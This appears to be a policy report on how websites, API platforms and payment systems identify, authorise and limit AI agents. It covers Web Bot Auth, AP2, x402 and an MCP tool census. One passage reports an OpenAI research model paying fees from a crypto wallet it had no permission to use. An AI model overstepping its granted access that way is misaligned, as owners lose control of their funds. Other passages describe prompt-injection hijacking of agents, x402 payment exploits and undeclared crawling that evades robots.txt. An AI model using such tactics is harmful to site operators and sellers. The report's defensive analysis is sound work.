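A valid signature proves that the sender held a key published at a particular web address. If the address is chatgpt.com, a website can conclude that the request came from OpenAI's systems. If the address is unfamiliar, the website learns only that it is dealing with the same party as last time. Meunier and Major stress that a signature does not show whether an agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request.

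An operator with a bad record can also abandon its address and start again at another. The draft includes no measures to prevent this, because the standard is meant for honest operators who want websites to recognise them. A missing signature proves little, because most web requests are unsigned, including nearly all those people make in their own browsers.

The signature also doesn't identify the user. IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the charter of the working group developing the standard, excludes methods of identifying users, describing a bot's intentions, tracking its reputation or spotting bots that don't take part. Leaving users out protects their privacy, since websites could use a key tied to one person to track that person from site to site. But if one customer of a popular agent uses it to harass a restaurant with false bookings, the restaurant sees the same operator's signature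 on every customer's requests and may have to choose between blocking all the agent's users and none.

Cloudflare argued in *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (November 2026) that websites lose sight of the millions of people agents act for. A Hashed User ID partly solves this by letting a website act against one account behind a shared agent (Rijo, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, 2026). Hashing turns an account's details into a code, so a website can recognise a returning account without learning whose it is. A restaurant could then refuse one customer, but this depends on the AI company making it hard for that customer to open a second account.

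### Know Your Agent

Some legal writers want agents to carry much more information. Chaffer's *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web* sets out four minimum requirements for "Know Your Agent" rules, loosely modelled on the checks banks make on new customers. The table applies them to an agent buying a plane ticket.

| Requirement | What the airline would learn | Does Web Bot Auth provide it? |
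|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which agent is making the request | Partly: it gives the address where the operator publishes its keys |
| Principal | Which person or organisation authorised the agent | No |
| Delegated scope | For example, one ticket, for at most $400, with permission the traveller can withdraw | No |
| Audit record | What the agent did, so that someone can check it against the permission | No, though the airline can keep its own log of signed requests |

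The second and third items would help an intermediary most, because they would let it refuse a purchase the agent's user had not allowed. A statement of scope would give an outside company some of the information about the user's restrictions that Hossain and colleagues' monitor had, but only if the user had set useful limits and the operator reported them truthfully. It would not help against a user who authorises the harm.

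Chaffer argues that these credentials should follow open standards and travel with the agent between platforms, so that an agent's standing does not depend on a few companies' private registries. But Chaffer accepts that an agent should act only where a platform permits it. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, also separates identity from permission, warning that websites will not be able to decide whether to admit an agent based on the identity layer now being built.

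The main official work in the United States is at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project on identifying agents, limiting their permissions, linking them to particular users and logging what they do. The same month, NIST started a wider AI Agent Standards Initiative, which includes research on agent security and identity (ANSI, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026).

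The project is still at an early stage. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme note for a November conference talk. NIST has published a summary of the comments and is still collecting views. More importantly for websites, the first phase deals with agents inside organisations that control both the agents and the systems they use. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work.

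### Signed agents, registries and the standard's progress

Cloudflare already had a list of "verified bots", such as search engine crawlers, which collect pages for the company that runs them. In August 2025 it added a category called "signed agents" for agents that work for many different users. Lee's *The age of agents* gives three conditions for inclusion: an end user generally directs the agent, the service it runs on signs its requests with Web Bot Auth, and the agent complies with Cloudflare's policy. The first four signed agents were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

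Operators apply through a form in Cloudflare's dashboard and say which of the two lists they want to join. Cloudflare publishes both lists, with the traffic it sees from each bot or agent. Corral, Singhal and colleagues, in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, summarise what Cloudflare expects of a well-behaved bot:

- It identifies itself honestly and gives contact details.
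- It doesn't flood websites with traffic or collect sensitive data.
- Its operator states a clear purpose that anyone can look up.
- Its operator uses separate bots for separate activities, so that a website can accept one and refuse another.
- It follows each website's instructions and never bypasses security measures.

Most of these rules concern conduct, which Cloudflare can observe only after it has admitted the bot to its list. Websites can still refuse a listed agent, because each site decides how to treat the agents Cloudflare recognises.

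A small website without a large CDN would struggle to find and judge the keys of thousands of agents. To help, Cloudflare proposed a registry, a list of the web addresses where operators publish their keys. Anyone can compile one, for instance for academic research bots, and a website can choose whose lists to trust. An accompanying "card" would give the operator's name, contact details, purpose and expected rate of requests. Operators write their own cards, so the information is only as reliable as the operator or whoever checks the list.

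Amazon helped develop the registry because its AgentCore customers' agents all signed with the same key. Amazon plans to give customers their own keys, which would let a website block one company's agent without blocking the rest. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) notes that separate keys still would not identify individual users.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has moved more slowly than the companies. It approved the working group's charter in October 2025 and set April 2026 as the deadline for finished specifications. After the first meeting, the group had no clear view of the scope of its work, according to slides in the IETF's *WebBotAuth Charter*. The group did not adopt the signature draft until 1 September 2026, and that version expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new one replaces it. The registry was still an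 individual proposal in June 2026, according to the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026).

Some companies now sign their agents' requests, though not always all of them. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests. Google signs some of its agent's requests and advises websites to keep relying mainly on IP addresses, according to Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*. Meta began signing some requests from its assistant Muse around 12 October 2026, about three weeks after Amazon had blocked Muse for not identifying itself. The timing suggests a response to Amazon, but Meta made no announcement. The bot-detection company DataDome found that few of Muse's requests had a signature, Rijo reports.

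Operators have less reason to sign if websites use the signature to turn their agents away. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, summarises a report from October that JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab were blocking agents from customer accounts and Delta was stopping them from booking tickets. Yelp admitted only agents whose operators paid for its data. Meta replied that businesses that block personal agents are also turning away the customers who use them. Some agents were blocked by accident because they set off defences against fraud and scraping, which a signature could prevent.

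### Keys, permissions and limits on API platforms

Web Bot Auth is for websites that people read. API platforms are built for software, and can require developers to register before their agents make any requests. The platform then gives each developer an API key, a long secret code that the agent sends with each request. The platform uses the key to identify which account to charge, limit or close.

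An API key is much weaker proof of a caller's identity than a signature. NIST's *Back to the Future* notes that anyone who obtains a key can use it, that it typically gives broad access to the service, and that developers often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Many users also share their own passwords with agents. The platform then cannot tell the agent from the user, and the agent's actions are recorded as the user's.

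OAuth, the system MCP uses to authorise agents, avoids much of this. The user logs in on the platform's own page and approves a list of permissions, called scopes. The platform then gives the agent a token, a temporary code that works only for those permissions. An agent that summarises a user's email might be allowed to read messages but not send them. If a prompt injection makes it try to forward the user's messages to a stranger, the email platform blocks the request because the token doesn't permit sending.

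Narrow permissions work only if the platform offers them and the developer asks for no more than the agent needs. NIST expects agents to make excessive permissions more dangerous, because an agent with a broad instruction may try many routes to its goal and use data or tools that nobody expected. Anyone who steals an ordinary token can use it until it expires. Newer systems tie the token to a private key, so a stolen copy is useless without the key.

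A platform can enforce rate limits, which cap the number of requests from an account in a given time, without judging what an agent is doing. If a social network limited each account to 100 posts a day, the campaign of 200,000 false posts over two weeks in Desai and Riedl's example would need at least 143 accounts. The limit would make the campaign harder but far from impossible, and its protection depends on how well the network detects that one person has opened all the accounts.

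Some platforms also review software before connecting it. Figma, a design software company, vets MCP clients and admits only those on an approved list, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *科技巨頭紛祭API存取限制 AI代理戰爭掀新篇章* (2026). Such a review can keep out a badly built client, but it is less useful for predicting what the client's users will later ask for.

### What happens when a platform withdraws access

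In late August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a widely used coding agent. SpaceX had completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker on 14 August, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Cursor Cutoff* (2026). OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service, and cited earlier breaches by companies owned by Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive. It proposed to end access on 12 November, giving the longest notice its contract allowed.

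About a million people paid for Cursor, and those who used OpenAI's models stood to lose direct access to them when OpenAI cut Cursor off. The AI Downside's *OpenAI Is Cutting Cursor Off From Its Models* (2026) notes that they could switch to another company's models or enter their own OpenAI key. The decision had a large effect on Cursor's business, but users could still run the same agent with the same model. To stop the agent itself, a platform would also have to find and close the accounts of users who entered their own keys. OpenAI based its decision on who owned Cursor and how the owner might behave, and did not accuse Cursor's users of any harm.

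A platform can't revoke access selectively if it lets programs connect without a key or an account. Reddit used to let programs download its posts as structured data without logging in. On 30 May 2026 it closed this anonymous route, and MCP servers that had used it to supply Reddit posts to Claude stopped working, 商傳媒 reported. The change cut off harmless users along with any Reddit had wanted to stop.

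### The dispute over Perplexity's undeclared crawling

The best-documented test of an agent operator that seemed to evade a CDN's rules is from August 2025, several months before Amazon sued Perplexity. Some of Cloudflare's customers had used robots.txt, a file in which a website asks bots not to visit some or all of its pages, to tell Perplexity to stay away. They had also blocked Perplexity's two declared bots by name, but they complained that Perplexity could still access their content.

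To investigate, Corral and colleagues at Cloudflare bought several new domain names and put websites on them. No search engine had indexed the sites, and nothing public pointed to them. Each site's robots.txt file barred all bots, and firewall rules blocked Perplexity's declared bots. The researchers then asked Perplexity's AI about the sites and received detailed answers about their contents.

Cloudflare's traffic records suggested that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bot, requests arrived from a program that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac. The program used IP addresses outside Perplexity's published list and switched between addresses and networks. Cloudflare attributed 3 to 6 million requests a day to it, across tens of thousands of domains, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared bot.

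The researchers ran the same test on ChatGPT, whose bot read the robots.txt file and stopped crawling. It also stopped when they removed the instruction from the file but showed it a block page, and no other program tried to crawl the site afterwards. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and extended a rule that blocks AI crawlers to cover the disguised program. The rule is also available to free customers.

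Perplexity replied that the 3 to 6 million requests Cloudflare had attributed to it came from Browserbase, a company that rents out browsers for agents, and that Perplexity itself made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through that service, according to PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding crawling activity*. It also suggested that Cloudflare wanted publicity. iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion* reports Perplexity's argument that an assistant fetching a page to answer a user's question is different from a crawler, and that a company that can't tell helpful assistants from threats should not decide which traffic is legitimate.

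Perplexity's reply is a serious challenge to Cloudflare's estimate of the volume. If Perplexity is right, it was responsible for at most 1.5% of the disguised requests. Outsiders can check little of Cloudflare's method, which it described only as a combination of machine learning and network signals. Cloudflare also sells protection against bots. But a mistake about volume would not explain how Perplexity could describe websites that nobody had publicised. Fast Company Middle East observed that Perplexity did not deny bypassing robots.txt. Perplexity defended the practice by arguing that a website that shows a page to a person should also show it to a bot acting for that person.

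Later that month Browserbase became one of Cloudflare's first signed agents. A Browserbase signature would have shown which service the disputed requests came from, but not which customer had sent them, which was what the two companies disagreed about. Separate keys for each customer, which are planned for AgentCore, could settle such disputes if the customer agreed to use one.

Cloudflare said its general bot detection had recognised all the disguised traffic it observed, and that none of this traffic passed the tests it sets for suspicious visitors. But Cloudflare could count only the disguised requests it recognised, so others may have gone undetected. The customers who complained had relied on rules that blocked Perplexity's bots by name, which a bot can avoid by no longer using that name.

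## How payment systems authorise and limit agents

A shop can use a Web Bot Auth signature to identify whose agent is visiting, but the signature doesn't show whether a customer has agreed to buy anything. Payment firms need to know both before they release money, so their schemes for agents combine a signature with a record of the customer's permission. Visa and Mastercard have extended their card networks to agents in this way. A newer standard, x402, lets an agent pay for a single web request, usually in stablecoins. Payments by either route pass through firms that could refuse them, but nearly all the limits now available are limits customers set to protect their own money.

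### A card purchase from enrolment to dispute

Three sets of rules cover different parts of a card purchase. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps shops recognise agents that Visa has approved. Mastercard's Agent Pay lets a cardholder give an agent a card with limits. AP2, an open protocol that Google introduced in 2025, sets a common format for the customer's permission and works with any means of payment.

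Suppose a customer wants an agent to buy running shoes for under $200 from one shop within the next hour, without asking again. The agent's developer must already have enrolled with Visa. Visa vets agents and gives each approved one its own signing key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, so it can turn a developer away before any purchase. The customer then adds a card, and the network replaces its number with a token made for that agent. The bank can later cancel the token without cancelling the card.

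Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent next drafts two mandates: a checkout mandate for what it may buy and a payment mandate for how it may pay. A "trusted surface", a screen run by software with no language model, shows both to the customer, who signs them. At this stage they are open mandates, because the agent has not yet chosen anything. They contain the customer's limits, along with the agent's public key so that no other agent can use them. The sample in AP2's *Payment Mandate* allows a payment of up to $200 to one named merchant and expires after an hour.

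PayPal describes an earlier version of AP2 with three mandates, called cart, intent and payment. Version 0.2 has only two types of mandate, each of which can be open or closed.

According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the agent signs its requests to the shop, and the shop checks the signature with the agent's public key, as in Web Bot Auth. The signed message can also state that the agent intends to look at or buy a particular product, and it can help the shop recognise a returning customer.

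The agent picks a pair at $199. The shop sends back a signed checkout, which fixes the goods and the price, and the agent signs two closed mandates for that one purchase, one for the checkout and one for the payment. In AP2's sample, the agent signs 13 seconds after the customer does. The shop confirms that the checkout mandate matches the checkout it issued and stays within the customer's limits. The credential provider, which holds the customer's payment details, checks the payment mandate in the same way before it releases the token, and the card network may check it too. The payment then goes through the acquirer and the network to the issuer as usual, and the issuer can still decline it.

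AP2 requires ordinary code to carry out all these checks, even at a company that uses a language model elsewhere. A prompt injection therefore cannot make a checker allow $300. It could still make the agent choose the worst pair in the shop at $199, which would pass every check.

If the customer disputes the purchase, the mandates and their receipts show what the customer approved and what the agent accepted. AP2 leaves it to others to decide who bears the loss. Mastercard has a similar record, Verifiable Intent. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reported that when Fortune asked who would be responsible for an incorrect or unauthorised purchase, Mastercard pointed to this record and did not name a responsible party. The record might show that the agent obeyed its mandate even if the customer received shoes two sizes too small.

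AP2 also has a simpler mode, in which the customer sees the final checkout and signs it. Most shoppers seem to want this. In a survey for the payments company ACI Worldwide, only 7% of American and British fashion shoppers said they would let an AI assistant buy without their approval under conditions they had set in advance.

The three schemes differ most in whom a shop has to trust. Visa's signature depends on Visa's own approval of the agent. Digital Transactions reports that Mastercard is building Web Bot Auth into Agent Pay and that American Express also plans to use it. AP2 relies on the signature of either the customer or an agent provider on a trusted list, and sets no admission test for agents. It is also optional. In the Universal Commerce Protocol, a shopping standard that works with AP2, mandates apply only if the shop and the agent's platform both declare support for them, according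 to the protocol's *AP2 Mandates*.

### A five-cent purchase through x402

Cards suit a $199 pair of shoes better than a five-cent lookup. The analytics firm Chainalysis found that over 87% of x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase incubated, were for less than 10 cents. Grigera Naón (2026) explains in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* that at that size, the cost of processing a card payment can exceed the price of the service.

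Coinbase launched x402 in May 2025. Its name comes from 402, "Payment Required", a response code that the web's designers reserved and hardly anyone used. Suppose an agent wants a company's latest accounts from a data service that charges five cents:

1. The agent requests the accounts.
2. The seller's server replies with code 402, the price, the token it accepts and the address of its wallet.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to pay five cents in USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by the company Circle.
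4. The agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
5. The seller passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that checks the signature and confirms that the wallet holds enough money.
6. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the network's fee. The program that controls USDC then moves the five cents.
7. The seller sends the accounts, sometimes before the payment has settled.

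An agent paying through x402 needs no card and no account with the seller. x402 does not set how much the agent may spend or confirm that the seller delivered anything (EconoTimes, *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps*, 2026). The basic payment also has no equivalent of a chargeback. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) proposes a way to make stablecoin purchases refundable when the seller delivers after payment.

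### Who could still refuse the five cents

Denton argued that chokepoints would remain even if agents paid in cryptocurrency. Four kinds of firm could stop this purchase.

| Firm | How it could refuse | How the agent's owner could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet provider | Decline to sign, or freeze the agent's wallet | Keep the signing key in the owner's own software |
| Facilitator | Decline to check or submit the payment | Buy from a seller that uses a different facilitator |
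| Token issuer | Block the wallet's address in the token's own program | Open a new wallet, or pay in another token |
| Exchange | Decline to sell tokens to the owner or convert them back | Earn tokens, or buy them privately |

The wallet provider is the easiest intermediary to leave. Signing a transaction takes only a key and some software, so a wallet provider's limits apply only to owners who choose to use one.

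Facilitators look more like card acquirers. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them handled 71% of x402 transactions in May 2026, and that the largest, Coinbase's, handled about a third. The seller normally chooses the facilitator, so an agent that Coinbase refused would be unable to pay any seller that relied on Coinbase. But sellers can switch. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts 30 facilitators on Base and describes a system that has no authoritative registry and that facilitators can join without permission. x402 also uses a kind of authorisation that anyone with a signed copy can submit to the blockchain. It has no equivalent of the bank approval that made spammers wait days or weeks for a new merchant account.

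The token issuer has by far the best coverage. USDC, which Circle issues, made up 98.8% of the dollar value of x402 payments on blockchains compatible with Ethereum. Circle can block an address from sending or receiving USDC wherever the payment comes from, and in August 2022 it froze about $75,000 held at addresses that the US government had just sanctioned. But Circle has trouble detecting which payments to block, because it sees two addresses and an amount but not who controls the wallets or why the agent is paying. It also has little time to check a new wallet before the first payment. Chainalysis found that in the third quarter of 2026 the median wallet made its first payment 18 minutes after its first deposit, down from 73 days in late 2025.

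Exchanges know more because they have to check their customers' identities, and Denton's argument depends mainly on them. An agent could avoid exchanges only by both earning and spending tokens, and so far there seems to be little to buy. Coinbase's catalogue advertised 25,163 x402 services on Base in June 2026, but those listings used only 811 payment addresses, of which 249 had ever earned at least $10. The catalogue does not include every seller, so the market is larger than these figures show.

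For now the evidence mostly supports Denton. Stablecoin payments have developed hubs of their own. Coinbase created the standard, runs the largest facilitator, supplies wallets and operates an exchange. But the hubs that are hardest to avoid, the issuer and the exchange, know the least about what an agent is buying. They could cut off a known criminal's wallet, but they couldn't distinguish a stranger's five-cent purchases from everyone else's.

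### What is on sale and what is still a trial

Several of these services are newer or less complete than their announcements suggest.

| Service | What it offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mastercard's virtual card for agents | A card with limits on spending and shops, or approval before each purchase | Mastercard began offering it on 17 September 2026 |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | Agent purchases that keep the card number from the shop | Visa was still deploying it in September 2026 |
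| Mastercard Agent Pay for Machines | Payments between agents, by card or stablecoin | Mastercard launched it in June 2026 and demonstrated it in October |
| AWS AgentCore payments | A budget and an expiry time for each payment session | Generally available since 18 August 2026 |
| Cloudflare Wallets | Stablecoin wallets for agents, with spending controls | Announced on 4 August 2026; at first users could only claim a name |
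| Cloudflare Monetization Gateway | Charges agents a small fee for each use of a website or service | Closed beta in the United States; wide release planned by early 2027 |

PYMNTS's *Mastercard and Alchemy Partner to Enable Everyday Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that Mastercard developed its virtual card option with Alchemy, a blockchain company. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026) covered the June launch of the machine service. In the October demonstration, the owner of a small snack business gave an agent $400 to run a social media campaign. The agent could pay for advertising space, images, music and a script. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents are shopping like never before*, reports that the tool runs on x402, which can arrange a payment by card as easily as by stablecoin. If sellers choose cards, the network and the customer's bank can still refuse the payment.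 The card companies have a commercial reason to want sellers to choose cards. A strategist at ACI Worldwide told Fortune that they were in a "land grab" to set the standards for agents' purchases.

With Cloudflare Wallets, a person or company puts money into a main account, and each agent gets a sub-wallet with a spending limit and a list of approved sellers (葉, *AI代理耗費五千萬美元加密貨幣 交易責任歸屬難題浮現*, 2026). When Cloudflare announced the product, only name reservation was live, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026), and people were already complaining that others had taken their names.

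Cloudflare's Monetization Gateway instead lets websites charge agents for access. Cloudflare quotes the agent a price, takes payment in USDC through x402 and then lets the agent in, according to *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* (Grigera Naón, 2026). Until now, content delivery networks have mostly had to admit agents, slow them down or block them. Charging is a milder option, and it would discourage someone who wants ten million pages much more than someone who wants one. At a tenth of a cent a page, ten million pages would cost $10,000.

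### Why a limit on each payment is not a budget

AP2's sample mandate caps each payment at $200 but sets no total. An agent that paid $199 every minute until the mandate expired would spend $11,940. Under AP2, such a mandate is meant for one purchase, and the agent may present it again only if the first attempt has failed. However, this rule relies on the agent to obey it, and the agent is the party the mandate is meant to restrain. A hijacked or faulty agent might ignore the rule, and the payment firm would notice only if it kept a record of used mandates.

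AP2 has a separate budget limit for mandates that an agent may use repeatedly. To apply it, the firm that checks the mandate has to add the new payment to all earlier ones and compare the total with the limit. This is more work than checking one payment because the firm needs a reliable running total, which two firms checking the same mandate would have to share. According to its documentation, Farigate, a service that checks agents' actions against AP2 mandates, records budget limits but does not yet enforce them across payments.

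The units could also cause errors. AP2 defines the cap on each payment as a whole number of cents, so $200 appears as 20000 in its sample, but another example in the same document has a cap of 100.50. A program that read 20000 as dollars would allow a payment a hundred times too large.

Small payments add up faster. Suppose a hijacked agent makes ten payments of 10 cents every second for an hour, or 36,000 payments in all. The table shows how much it could spend under different limits, assuming it has enough money and willing sellers.

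| Limit | Spent in the hour |
|---|---|
| 10 cents a payment | $3,600 |
| 10 cents a payment, and $50 to each of 20 sellers | $1,000 |
| 10 cents a payment, and $50 a session, if the agent can open new sessions | $3,600 |
| 10 cents a payment, and $50 in total | $50 |

Only the last limit does what most people would expect of a budget. The second has a problem similar to one that Dakota, a payments company, guards against. Without an overall ceiling, each payee in Dakota's system has a separate budget, so adding a new payee raises the total that an agent can spend. Dakota therefore requires customers to set an overall ceiling before they can add a new payee. As the third row shows, session budgets like AWS's have the same weakness as the session-based rules in AWS's gateway.

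Even a true budget limits spending only from the wallet it is set on. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that in June 2026 an OpenAI research model paid test-network fees from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use.

A limit on total spending also doesn't restrict what the payments achieve together. An agent with a $50 budget could spend $20 on a list of names, $15 on a web address that resembles a bank's and $10 on sending emails, and have most of what it needs for a fraud. InfoQ notes that Cloudflare's controls apply to single payments and leave combinations to the application that runs the agent. A fraudster running the agent would control that application and could omit any such check.

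### How x402 fared in security tests

Ling, Chen and colleagues tested x402's official software kits and one company's live system. They found four kinds of flaw, and in the worst cases every attempt to get something without properly paying succeeded.

The first flaw is that the buyer's signature covers the seller, the amount, a one-time number and an expiry time, but not the item. A buyer can therefore sign a payment for one item and attach it to a request for another at the same price. The seller's software has to catch the switch, but the official kits often failed to. The Python and TypeScript versions didn't check the item. The Java version compared the request with a field that the buyer could change after signing, and the Go version left the check to the facilitator.

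The second flaw is a race condition in which a buyer sends the same payment with many requests at once, and the server answers several of them before the blockchain records the transfer. The third affects services with variable prices, where the buyer authorises a maximum but can then run up a larger bill. In the fourth, the seller does the work and the payment then fails.

Ling and colleagues also examined AI services that charge by the length of the answer. A model may do a lot of hidden reasoning before giving a short answer, and the seller pays for the computing time. They proved that no price based only on the visible answer can be fair to honest buyers and also protect the seller from someone who writes questions to provoke long reasoning. They estimated that such questions could inflate the hidden work of ten commercial models by 35 to 3,213 times. Their proposed defences left the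 attacker with no advantage and added 2.8% overhead. They reported all the flaws to the companies concerned.

*Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026), a separate study of the same system, examined replayed payments, paid content that leaks through web caches, and ways to influence which seller an agent picks. It used a local test system and four public endpoints that handle test money. It also audited other software kits in TypeScript, Python and Rust.

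Most of these attacks cheat the seller, so sellers have a strong incentive to fix them. Enforcement also suffers because the signed payment is not tied to the item, so a facilitator ordered to block payments for stolen passwords could not rely on it to show what the agent had bought. If a seller offered stolen passwords and weather forecasts at the same price, the two payments would look alike.

### How existing financial rules apply

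Most of the rules that apply to agents' payments were written before the agents existed. Since 2019, payment firms in the European Union have generally had to check two independent proofs of a customer's identity before an online payment, and tie the approval to a specific amount and payee. This rule works well when an agent shows its user the final checkout, but it is hard to apply when the agent shops alone, because the user approves the limits before anyone knows the price or perhaps even the seller. In that case, firms may need to rely on an exemption.

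In the United States, federal rules limit what consumers lose when someone makes an unauthorised payment from their bank account, usually to $50 if they report it promptly. But a payment does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the card or password to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The rules were written for people, and it is unclear how they apply to software. A bank could argue that a customer who gave an agent a debit card authorised whatever it bought, and the customer could reply that a thief had taken control of the agent through prompt injection.

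Regulators have also begun to consider AI agents. In November 2025, Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines on how financial firms should manage the risks of AI, including agents. The guidelines cover firms' use of their own AI and would not by themselves restrict an outsider's agent. In January 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened a review of how AI, including agents that act for customers, could change retail finance.

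Stablecoin law comes closer to Denton's idea of a power to cut off access. A US law of July 2025 requires stablecoin issuers to have the technical ability to freeze tokens, to obey lawful orders to do so, and to follow rules against money laundering. It takes effect by 18 January 2027. A court could then order an issuer to freeze an agent's wallet, as it could anyone else's, but someone would first have to identify the wallet and show grounds for the order. None of these rules creates a register of wallets controlled by agents or requires firms to give agents' payments extra scrutiny.

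### Whose interests the limits protect

AP2 defines eight limits for a payment mandate. They cover whom the agent may pay, how often, by what method and through which payment firm, as well as the size of each payment, the total, the dates, and which checkout the payment belongs to. All eight protect the payer. A fraudster who runs an agent can sign a mandate with loose limits, and the agent will then pass every check because it is doing what its owner wants.

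| Rule | Who benefits | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Caps, approved sellers, expiry times | The payer | AP2, Mastercard's virtual card, AWS, Cloudflare Wallets |
| Vetting and signing of agents | Shops, and customers whom a fake agent might deceive | Visa's and Mastercard's programmes |
| Signed records of permission | Whoever has the better case in a dispute | AP2, Mastercard's Verifiable Intent |
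| Identity checks, sanctions, freezing orders | The public | General financial law, for people and agents alike |
| A register of agents' wallets, or a cap on all the agents of one owner | The public | Denton's proposal suggests the register; AP2 has neither |

Card networks could do more to protect the public with their existing systems. Visa decides which agents to approve, so it could refuse or drop a developer whose agents repeatedly harm strangers, much as the networks drop merchants. This would work only at shops that require an approved agent, because elsewhere the developer's agents could still pay with an ordinary card number.

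AP2 also allows anyone to define new kinds of limit, so a government or a network could write one that bars an agent from, for example, renting computers above a certain size. The limit would normally apply only if the customer's mandate included it, and a customer planning harm would leave it out. To make the limit effective, a card network would have to reject any agent's payment whose mandate lacked it.

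To protect privacy, AP2 sends the list of goods to the shop, while the payment firms receive the seller, the amount and a code computed from the checkout. A card network can use the code to confirm that a payment belongs to a particular purchase, but cannot tell from it whether the agent bought shoes or a day's use of a thousand computers. A network that wanted to restrict what agents buy would therefore have to rely on the shop to check the goods, even though the shop benefits from the sale.

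## How much agent activity passes through a checkpoint

Intermediaries can refuse only the agents whose requests reach them. The share of agent activity that reaches them is the coverage term in the formula for harm prevented, and nobody seems to have measured it directly. The nearest substitute is a count of the tools developers publish for agents and their downloads, which suggests that a few companies supply much of what agents use. But tools with open-ended access, such as browser control, already account for nearly half of downloads, and they make an agent harder to recognise and refuse.

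### A census of 177,436 tools

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) counts the tools on public MCP servers that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Most of the servers came from GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the rest from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers.

The search produced 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and projects that no GitHub user had starred, then had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, discard entries that were only documentation or unrelated code. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, or about nine tools each. The model then classified them in three ways:

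- **Impact.** Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by sending an email.
- **Generality.** A narrow-purpose tool works in one fixed setting, such as a single company's API. A general-purpose tool gives open-ended access, such as control of a web browser or the ability to run any code.
- **Task.** Each tool went under the kind of work it would help with, using a US government list of occupations.

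To check the model, people with advanced degrees in machine learning labelled samples of 100 without seeing its answers. They agreed with it 81% of the time on impact and 72% on generality. After Stein corrected for agreement that would happen by chance, the score for generality was only 0.3, where 1 is perfect. The figures on open-ended access are therefore rougher than those on action tools.

Stein estimated use from monthly download counts on npm and PyPI, two public registries from which developers install software. These counts were available for 3,854 of the servers. A download shows that somebody installed a server, but not whether an agent called it. Stein also had to assume that each download meant one use of every tool on the server. A server with six action tools and four reading tools therefore adds six action uses per download, even if the agent only reads.

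### Tools that act and tools that go anywhere

By this measure, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use in 16 months. Intermediaries have more reason to check these tools than read-only ones, so good coverage is potentially more valuable than before. The figures don't show that agents act more often, because an agent with a browser tool may read fifty pages for every button it presses. Most action tools support work of medium importance, such as editing files. Finance is the main exception, with many more action tools than one would expect given its high stakes.

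General-purpose tools made up 14.3% of the tools but 45.4% of downloads. Their share of monthly downloads grew from 41% to 50% over the period, and 94% of general-purpose server downloads involved tools that can act. Stein concludes that consequential actions increasingly happen in the least controlled settings.

If an agent orders goods through a shop's own MCP server, the shop sees the developer's account and the exact request, and can refuse either. If the agent instead uses the shop's website in a browser, its request still reaches the shop, so coverage is the same, but the agent is probably harder to detect because it looks like a human customer. A tool that runs code or edits files on the owner's computer may not contact any outside company, in which case outside coverage is zero.

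Browser control also makes substitution easier. If an API platform cancels an agent's key, an agent that already has a browser can try the company's website without new software. The owner doesn't have to find another supplier, unlike a seller of counterfeit drugs, who had to find another bank.

### What official servers give their publishers

Registered companies such as PayPal, Stripe and Google publish "official" servers. These servers hold fewer than 5% of the tools in the census but had 45 million of the 78 million downloads, or 58%. The top 1% of servers accounted for 79% of downloads on npm and 43% on PyPI.

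This looks like a promising set of hubs. A publisher whose official server connects to its own service has the usual powers of an API platform. It can use them even against an agent that reaches the same API through someone else's server.

However, the 58% includes servers that give access to things their publishers don't own. Microsoft's Playwright server, for example, lets an agent control a browser on any website. Microsoft could stop offering it, but copies already on developers' computers would keep working. Action tools rose from 21% to 71% of downloads among official servers, and Stein attributes much of the rise to general tools like Playwright. The share of agent activity that official publishers could refuse is therefore below 58%, perhaps well below.

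The concentration also means that the percentages could move noticeably if the model put one very popular server in the wrong category. Stein recorded each server's tools only once, so a server that gained action tools during 2025 may count as having had them from the beginning.

### Servers written with AI help

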